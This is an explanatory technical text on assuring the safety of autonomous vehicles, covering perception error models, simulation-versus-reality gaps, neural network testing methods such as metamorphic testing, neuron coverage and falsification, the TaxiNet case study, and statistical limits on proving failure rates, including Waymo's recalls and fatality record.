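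| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in plain view 40 m ahead on a dry road | A pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead |
| Unknown | A costume that nobody tested and the network recognises | A costume that nobody tested and the network misses |

Testing and road experience reveal previously unknown scenarios. The manufacturer then changes the design to make the known unsafe ones safe, or narrows the operating domain to exclude them. Nobody can list the unsafe scenarios that remain unknown, so the manufacturer has to argue that they are rare enough. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for what counts as rare enough.

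### Five kinds of environment model

| Model | What it leaves out | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | How often anything happens, and everything beyond the bounds | Measurements showing that the bounds hold throughout the domain |
| Probability distributions | Dependence between events, unless someone models it | Estimated rates, including how often events occur together |
| Recorded data | How the scene would have changed had the car acted differently | A representative sample, taken with comparable sensors |
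| Physics simulators | Effects that nobody programmed | Matched runs in the simulator and on a real vehicle |
| Learned simulators | Events that are rare or absent in the training data | Matched runs, with separate checks on rare events |

The RSS rule for following distance uses worst-case bounds, so it covers every way the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s², including ways nobody has thought of. The rule is cautious because the rear car must keep the same gap however rarely anyone brakes that hard.

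Distributions let engineers weigh common events against rare ones, but the result can depend heavily on the chosen rates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated random hazards at junctions and found that the risk of a serious accident depended mostly on how often the driving policy, the software that chooses manoeuvres, failed. Perception failures added little because they were rare in the model, so the conclusion might well be different with a worse perception system.

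Averages can mislead too. Khan and colleagues mention that developers may use idealised friction values for roads. If 70% of roads are dry and 30% wet, the average deceleration in the braking example is 7.1 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 20.5 m. A car that relied on this figure would leave more room than it needs on dry roads and nearly 6 m too little on wet ones.

Recordings contain real light, dirt and pedestrians, but they don't change in response to the software under test. If the software brakes half a second earlier than the car that made the recording, the next pictures show the pedestrian from the wrong distance. A simulator solves this by computing each new picture from the car's new position. Physics simulators use equations for light, sensors and tyres. Learned simulators use networks trained on recordings, for instance to rebuild a street so that a virtual camera can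 move through it, or to make other drivers react as real ones did.

Learned simulators can produce very convincing pictures, but Lambertenghi and colleagues class these pictures as synthetic, however much real data went into them. A simulator can also share a pedestrian detector's blind spots. If both learned from the same recordings, a kind of pedestrian missing from those recordings will probably be missing from the tests too.

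The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour. Of these, 222 include some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 report more than one family of metrics, out of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. This matters because a simulator can be accurate in one respect and still give the wrong test result. If it makes a test easier than it would be in reality, it creates false confidence, and if it makes the test harder, engineers waste time on failures that would never happen on the road. A realism score for the simulator's images is weak evidence that a car stops in time for a pedestrian, and comparing matched stops in the simulator and on a test track provides much better evidence.

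### Modelling the errors of perception

Since the driving policy acts on a list of detected objects, engineers can skip the pictures and simulate only the mistakes in the list. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define a perception error model as a function that takes the true objects around the car, W, and returns approximately what the car would perceive:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

E stands for the errors, which include missed objects and wrong positions. The simulator feeds the altered list directly to the driving policy. This takes far less computation than generating camera images.

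They built their model from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 street scenes lasting 20 seconds each. They replayed the scenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its output with the data set's annotations. They divided the space around the car into cells, using sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 m, and sorted the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility. For every combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated seven numbers. Two are the probabilities that the system detects an object it detected at the previous step and that it detects one it missed at that step. These define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The other five numbers describe errors in distance and direction. For cells with little data, they also drew on neighbouring cells.

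The team made one such model for a camera, one for lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and one for camera, lidar and radar combined. They ran one scenario, in which a pedestrian walked out in front of the car, 500 times with each model. The car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera setup had detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but got the pedestrian's position wrong, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem.

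These models also have gaps. This one does not simulate detections of objects that aren't there, so engineers cannot use it to study needless braking. The annotations in nuScenes come only twice a second, so they are a coarse guide to how misses cluster at ten images a second. Properly validating a model built from real data requires physical tests, to compare the car's behaviour under the model with its behaviour under real sensors. Checking only the size and distribution of the errors is simpler but arguably less effective, according to Piazzoni and colleagues.

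The form of the model also depends on its use. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias. The bounded bias suits a proof, where it can serve as a perception contract, while random jumps are suited to estimating how often the car will fail.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports the argument that simulators may not need photorealistic images to judge safety if the simulated errors have the right characteristics and probabilities. That seems correct, but the condition is hard to meet because the probabilities have to include how each error depends on the previous one.

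### Why misses cannot be multiplied

Suppose the network in the braking example misses a pedestrian in 10% of pictures. On a dry road the car can travel 21.0 m, which takes 1.51 s, before it must have recognised the pedestrian, so it can count on 15 usable pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 15 is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. This is a billionth of the risk budget, which allows one failure in a million emergencies.

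On a wet road the car has only 13.8 m, or 0.99 s, which guarantees 9 usable pictures. It also gets the tenth picture counted earlier, unless the camera's timing is unlucky. Assuming independence, the failure probability with 9 pictures is now 10⁻⁹, still a thousandth of what the budget allows.

Now suppose that the network never detects one pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because their coat matches the wall behind them. The car fails in every emergency that involves such a person, so its failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the budget. Neither dry roads nor a faster camera would prevent these failures. Yet the average miss rate per picture rises only from 10% to 10.009%, a change that a test on separate pictures would almost certainly not reveal.

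Misses can also cluster less strongly. The middle row of the table below is for a Markov chain in which half of all misses are followed by another miss and the average miss rate is still 10%. The chance of missing every picture is then 0.1 × 0.5¹⁴ on a dry road and 0.1 × 0.5⁸ on a wet one.

| Assumption about misses | Dry road, 15 pictures | Wet road, 9 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
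| Half of all misses lead to another miss | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Independent, but one pedestrian in 10,000 is never seen | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

Only the first row meets the budget, and it is the least realistic of the three. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) observes that standard tracking software assumes detections are independent from one moment to the next, but real detections at nearby times are highly correlated. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted errors into a simulated car's perception and found that their effect on safety depended significantly on how long they lasted.

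*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses a worked example to show how the assumption enters a safety argument. A car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar network that runs ten times a second. Its tracking software drops an object only after the network has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash then takes five more misses, so a crash requires at least 14 misses out of at most 55 chances to detect the stopped car.

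| Scene | Lidar frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper limit (99% confidence) | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting the bounds by how common each kind of scene is gives a total of about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of this, even though the network did slightly better in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. More data would fix that, but the last column would still assume that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it, and one such car in 10,000 would roughly double the total.

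### Repeating simulated tests on a real car

The most informative recent measurement of the reality gap used a model car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove the car around indoor tracks and ran the same tests in a simulated copy. They also tested the real car with simulated sensor data, and with virtual obstacles added to its real sensor data.

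The tests covered two driving systems. In the end-to-end system, one neural network turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system found obstacles with a depth sensor, then planned a path around them. The harder test in the first room had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A second room had a different track and a background that the end-to-end network had not seen in training. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

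| Test setup | End-to-end, hard test | Modular, hard test | End-to-end, new room | Modular, new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, real surroundings | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Simulation only | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensors | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not run | Not run |
| Real car, virtual obstacles | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In pure simulation, the end-to-end system failed a test that the real car passed every time, and both systems passed tests where the real car failed. Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real car's failure counts in every column.

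When given the true positions of the obstacles, the modular system completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so the earlier failures came from perception. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate (its left turns were 45% too tight), but that error did not cause failures in this test.

The samples are small. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as four failures in eight against none in eight would still occur about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as five in five against none in five would occur less than 1% of the time. Results from a slow model car indoors also don't necessarily transfer to a full-size one, and the gap between simulation and reality may be quite different on public roads. But the experiment shows that a simulator can overstate some failure rates and understate others, so engineers can't correct for its errors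 by adding a safety margin to its results.

Results from simulation can also agree with those from real driving. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared simulated findings with two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. Recognition became unreliable in the real drives much as it had in simulation. The paper concludes that its synthetic data is valid for assessing vehicles, but two drives are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

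### Closed freeways and the open world

In June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

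On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place measures to improve how the vehicles got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began updating the software on 16 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the vehicle when it detects that the vehicle may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to allow more help from remote staff. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

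Any list of freeway scenarios would include roadworks, but it may not include the particular arrangement of signs, cones and traffic that the software cannot handle. The recall therefore gives some support to those who doubt that engineers can describe an open world well enough. Burton and McDermid argue that unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems of this kind, and that interactions between several conditions are the hardest to predict. They add that if a model lacks some aspect of the world altogether, only measures from outside the system can reveal the gap.

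The usual reply is that engineers don't need a complete list. They can restrict the domain until the remaining surprises are few or mild, and have the car detect when it reaches the edge. Limiting speed is the clearest example. At 30 km/h the car in the braking example stops in 8.5 m on a dry road and 11.1 m on a wet one, so it can stop for anything it recognises 15 m ahead, even if nobody listed it. Operators do restrict domains in practice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another defect in Waymo's vehicles, which might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the vehicles' maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

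The reply is strong where someone can check the limit without relying on the car's own perception, as when a weather service reports heavy rain or a road authority publishes tomorrow's closures. It is much weaker where the car has to detect the limit itself. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone also fails to recognise that it has left its domain, and software that flags unfamiliar inputs may not help if the cones and signs look familiar. Waymo's remedy allows for some of this uncertainty, since the vehicle now slows down even when it detects only a possible construction zone.

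## Testing to find failures before release

Waymo's construction-zone defect became apparent on public freeways. Manufacturers test before release, hoping to find such defects sooner. These tests are most useful when they make the system fail, because engineers can then look for the cause and fix it. The tests do not measure how often the system will fail on the road.

### How conventional testers choose, judge and stop

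A tester uses the specification to choose inputs, especially values on either side of a threshold, and to determine the correct output for each test. For example, a routine might apply the brakes if the car has recognised a pedestrian within its stopping distance or if the driver presses the pedal. If the car needs 26.2 m to stop on a wet road, the tester might try one pedestrian at 26 m and another at 27 m.

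To decide when to stop, testers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and branch coverage requires every decision to come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, cite it as a requirement of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Four tests out of a possible eight satisfy it for the braking routine:

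| Test | Pedestrian recognised | Within stopping distance | Pedal pressed | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in recognition, tests 1 and 3 only in distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would expose the mistake.

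None of this works for the network that recognises the pedestrian. Its specification has no threshold between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" that a tester could test on both sides, and doesn't state the right answer for a new picture. Code coverage doesn't help either, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code for most of the networks tested.

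### Judging an output without a label

A test oracle is the person or procedure that determines whether a test's output is correct. For a perception network, the oracle is usually a person who labels images, which is slow and expensive when a computer can generate thousands of new images an hour. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists other options, including safety properties, metamorphic testing and differential testing.

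Metamorphic testing compares the outputs of two related runs. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7, but knows that the sine of −0.7 must be the same number with the opposite sign. If a program breaks this relation, at least one of its answers is wrong.

A similar relation for the pedestrian network is that adding light rain to a picture should not make a pedestrian vanish. A tester could check it as follows:

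1. Take 1,000 dry-weather pictures in which the network reports a pedestrian.
2. Add light rain to each picture.
3. Run the network on the rainy versions.
4. Record a failure wherever it no longer reports a pedestrian within 0.5 m of the original position.

If 30 pedestrian detections disappear when rain is added to the images, the tester has 30 cases to investigate without having labelled anything. Some may be harmless, for example if the network had mistaken a signpost for a pedestrian and no longer does so in the rain. The test also overlooks every pedestrian the network misses both with and without rain.

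The relation holds only while the rain is light. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites findings that rain can blur a picture and alter its edges, brightness and contrast. In a downpour a person might not see the pedestrian either, so the tester needs a limit on how heavy the artificial rain can be, perhaps based on experiments on human vision like those of Hu and colleagues. The artificial rain must also resemble real rain. *DeepRoad* used generative networks to generate the rain, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator.

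Relations for a whole car need similar care. *DeepRoad* assumes that a change of weather leaves the steering unchanged, while *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a car should slow down when the weather turns from sunny to rainy. Both are sensible, but a car already waiting at a red light would violate the second because it cannot slow down any further.

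Differential testing gives the same input to several systems and looks for disagreement. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a network correctly steered left for one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version. If other networks still steer left for the darker image, the disagreement reveals the error. But networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and this method can't detect an error they all share.

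### Neuron coverage

As a replacement for code coverage, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage. A neuron, a single unit in a layer, counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

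The DeepXplore tool starts from unlabelled inputs and changes them step by step to make several networks disagree and to activate neurons that no test has yet activated. The calculation resembles training, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. It found thousands of errors, averaging about one a second on a laptop, and its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

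In one example of why coverage matters, a network has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it might mistake a clown for a car only when both are active. Neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so pictures of a red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons without testing the network on a clown.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes tests better. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks that classified digits or objects, or steered a car. They used two standard attack methods to alter the images so that the networks made errors, and added a term to each attack to activate more neurons. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three qualities of a test suite.

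| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that cause an error | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images are | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first row partly reflects the design of the experiment, because the attacks had to pursue two aims at once. They succeeded on an average of 65% of images when activating more neurons was given no weight, and on 35% when it was given the greatest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude only that raising neuron coverage is a poor objective for generating tests, not that the measure is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a plausible explanation for the earlier, favourable results: the search for adversarial examples found the faults, and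 coverage contributed little.

Later measures go beyond single neurons. Surprise coverage measures how far the neuron outputs on a test are from those on the training data. Input domain coverage ignores the neurons. It uses a second network to reduce each picture to a few features, then counts the combinations of features that the tests include. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews these measures and criticises a 2023 measure called Neural Coverage, which rises as neuron outputs become more spread out. Adding tests can lower Neural Coverage. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

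*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes measuring coverage of road situations and known hazards instead of neuron coverage. In the braking example, a tester might combine two road surfaces, three levels of light, two directions of approach and four ranges of walking speed. Each of the 48 combinations needs tests, with extra tests near the boundary between stopping in time and hitting the pedestrian. This is a more sensible stopping rule because it relates to the hazard. It still depends on the list of properties, and this list does not include whether the pedestrian's coat matches the wall.

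### Searching for a failure

Falsification replaces a fixed set of tests with an automated search for runs that violate the specification. The engineer chooses which quantities in a scenario can vary, simulates one combination of values, and scores the run against the specification. An algorithm then uses the score to choose the next combination. The score is usually the robustness value from signal temporal logic, which is negative when the run violates the specification.

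In a variant of the braking example, a van parked 40 m ahead hides a pedestrian who sets off towards the road from 2 m outside the car's path. The pedestrian stops on entering the path, and the network recognises them as soon as they enter it. The search varies the pedestrian's speed from 0.5 to 3 m/s and the friction coefficient of the road from 0.51 to 0.82, which corresponds to braking at 5 to 8 m/s².

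The rule is that when the pedestrian enters the path, the car must either have room to stop or have gone past already. Because the rule contains an "or", its robustness is the larger of two margins:

- the distance to the pedestrian minus the stopping distance
- the distance from the pedestrian to the back of the car, once the car has passed

This search changes one quantity per run and keeps the change if the score falls:

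| Run | Pedestrian speed (m/s) | Friction | Distance to pedestrian (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 28.9 | 19.0 | +9.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 30.7 | 19.0 | +11.7 (change rejected) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 26.1 | 19.0 | +7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 26.1 | 21.8 | +4.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 21.5 | 21.8 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 21.5 | 26.2 | −4.7 |

The fifth run finds a collision. Testing only the extreme values would have missed it, because all four combinations of the slowest and fastest pedestrian with the lowest and highest friction are safe. A fast pedestrian appears while the car is still far away, and a very slow one reaches the car's path after the car has passed, assuming the car is 5 m long. On the wettest road, the car hits any pedestrian walking at about 0.6 to 2.0 m/s, which includes an ordinary walking pace.

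Here a formula gives each score, but in practice every run is a full simulation with many more quantities, and engineers use more elaborate search algorithms. Some spread the samples evenly, while others concentrate on regions where earlier scores were low. A search that finds no failures does not prove the system safe, because failures may lie between the samples.

### Searching the network and the car separately

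The score in the example changes gradually over most of the range, so the search can keep moving toward lower scores. A network's errors change less smoothly, and a slight change in brightness can turn a detection into a miss and make the score jump. There are also far too many possible pictures to search.

Compositional falsification deals with this by dividing the search. Dreossi and colleagues first run the car with a perfect network and with one that is always wrong. They then search the real network alone for errors, but only in the situations where those two runs ended differently. Finally, they run the whole car on the errors they find.

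They tried this on a simulated emergency braking system that relied on its camera only for obstacles more than 30 m away, because radar covered the rest. They searched the network, AlexNet, by varying three properties of a picture of a stationary car on a desert road: the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness. AlexNet often missed a car in the middle of the road. When the braking car started 45 m away at 27 mph, one such miss led to a collision and a score of −23.86. When the stationary car was moved to one side of the picture, the network recognised it and the score was +9.09.

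Other errors were harmless. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car in one isolated case, but at a distance of 4.88 m, where the system used radar. Testing the network alone would have counted that miss as heavily as one that causes a crash. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of properties to vary. A search over position, distance and brightness, for example, cannot reveal that a network misses cars of a particular colour.

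### Writing scenarios as programs

Search tools need scenarios in a precise form. Scenic, the Berkeley group's scenario language, lets an engineer write a short program that places the objects, gives ranges for whatever can vary, and states how likely each value is. A program for the search above would place the van and the pedestrian relative to the car and give the pedestrian's speed as a range. Each run produces one concrete scene, discarding any that break a stated constraint. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) extended Scenic so that a search algorithm can control some values while others remain random. For example, the algorithm might choose the distance between two cars while their colours vary as they do in real traffic.

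Language models can now write much of the test material. In *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (2024), Zheng, Mok and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into scenarios written in a small custom language. They checked the scenarios at several levels, then translated them into simulator scripts. In the resulting tests, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, another hit the vehicle in front, and a third did not react to a pedestrian crossing the road.

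The 2026 agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describes two later tools of this kind. TARGET starts from traffic regulations, and SAFE starts from accident reports, including sketches of the road. The agenda recommends that other software check anything a language model writes for syntax, consistency and physical feasibility before anyone runs it. If a check or a run fails, the model gets the result and tries again.

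These checks do not show that a test requires the right behaviour. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations. In its prompt's example, the rule is that a driver must stop at a steady red light before entering the crosswalk or intersection. The derived relation requires only that the car slow down when someone adds a red light to the scene, so a car that slowed and then drove through would pass. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) reports a relation written by ChatGPT in which altering the brightness should not "significantly" change the detected objects, but an engineer still has to decide what counts as significant.

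### Finding and fixing the failures of TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used falsification to test and redesign TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller steers using those estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. It gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

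Their Scenic program varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m to one side, they relaxed the rule to allow it ten seconds to reach the 1.5 m band, where it then had to stay until the end of the 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs in the X-Plane flight simulator, TaxiNet met the rule in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

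Plotting the scores against each quantity helped to explain the failures. The system did badly in early morning light, and it veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons, although the pictures were bright and sharp. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture soon after noon, and when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped. They also reran the failures with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the rule every time, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

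They retrained the network on new simulated pictures, using the same number as before:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained on extra scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last version also did better at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres there. It did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

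Fixing failures one at a time can make a system worse overall. The researchers also took the network with the 82% success rate, added 20% more pictures to its training data, and continued training it. The success rate rose to 85% when the extra pictures came from the whole runway, but fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing. An engineer who retested only the crossing could have missed this drop. A fair test of a fix therefore needs new scenes from the whole operational domain, as well as the scenes that prompted the fix.

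The improvement from 55% to 86% also applies only to X-Plane. The new training pictures and the test runs came from the same simulator and much the same Scenic program, so the retrained networks were tested in conditions very close to those in their training data. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype never intended for deployment.

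### Verdicts that change and failures that could not happen

The same test may give different results in a simulator and on a track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, as it turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario, of which 2% were unsafe, and repeated seven of them on a test track in 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 based on safe simulations were safe.

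The researchers repeated one of the unsafe simulations four times on the track, which resulted in a collision, a smaller violation and two comfortable passes. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand. But the simulations varied too. When the researchers simulated the settings from track runs five times each, the car followed a somewhat different path each time. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

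When identical runs can give different results, it is easy to believe that a fix has worked when it hasn't. Suppose a scenario fails in 20% of identical runs. If an engineer changes the software and runs the scenario once more, it will pass 80% of the time even if the change did nothing. The chance that an ineffective change passes every run falls below 5% only after 14 runs. Engineers should therefore repeat important runs, record how many fail, and treat a widely varying result as a possible defect.

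Some failures found in testing are unrealistic or unavoidable. An attack program can find a pattern of noise that hides a pedestrian from a network, but ordinary weather will hardly ever produce that exact pattern. A search may also produce a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out too close to the car for any system to stop. The TaxiNet researchers avoided the equivalent problem by choosing starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time. They also noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain when the rain setting was below about 25%, so they avoided settings between zero and that level so that they would not count dry runs as tests in light rain.

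A failure on an odd-looking simulated image can still reveal a real weakness, though. If a network misses a simulated pedestrian whose legs look slightly wrong, the image may be to blame, or the network may also miss real people in long coats. Engineers can find out by recreating the scene on a test track, but Fremont, Kim and colleagues needed about eight people and a full day for some 25 runs, so they can test only a few of the failures from a large search this way.

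## Estimating a failure rate from tests and road miles

When engineers search for failures, they deliberately choose cases where the car is likely to fail, so the share of those runs that fail doesn't indicate how often the car will fail on the road. To estimate that rate, they need trials in which situations occur as often as they would in ordinary use, and they usually need a great many.

### How many failure-free trials a target requires

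Suppose a car gets through n emergencies without a failure. If each emergency has the same chance p of ending in failure, whatever happened in the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

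p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 such trials, for example, the bound is about 1%.

The risk budget in the braking example allows one failure per million emergencies, so the car would have to handle 3 million emergencies without failing. At one emergency per 100 hours, that takes 300 million hours of driving. A thousand test cars driving ten hours a day would need 82 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million emergencies. The bound also holds only if the test emergencies are a fair sample of those the car will meet and the software never changes.

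Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule of three requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers can't avoid this much testing by building several versions of the program, testing each to a modest standard and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, they argued, and confirming independence to the required precision takes just as much testing.

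### Deaths per mile

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

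Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's calculation. At human drivers' fatality rate, about three people would have died over that distance. If nobody had died, the fleet would have nearly passed RAND's test.

But Waymo's fleet was in two fatal crashes in roughly its first 127 million miles, according to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), which says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, in September 2025, a Waymo was pulling into a car park when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of a second car, and the rider died in hospital. That is the only death mentioned in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of serious crashes from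 mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August, after the period that the mileage figure covers.

Even if there were no other deaths before July, the difference between two deaths and the expected three is not statistically significant. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth of to more than double the human rate.

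Because of the same uncertainty, the record is also weak evidence that the fleet is more dangerous than average. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is a worse rate than the American average of one per 80 million. The arithmetic is correct, but a fleet that exactly matched the average would have two or more deaths in 127 million miles about 47% of the time.

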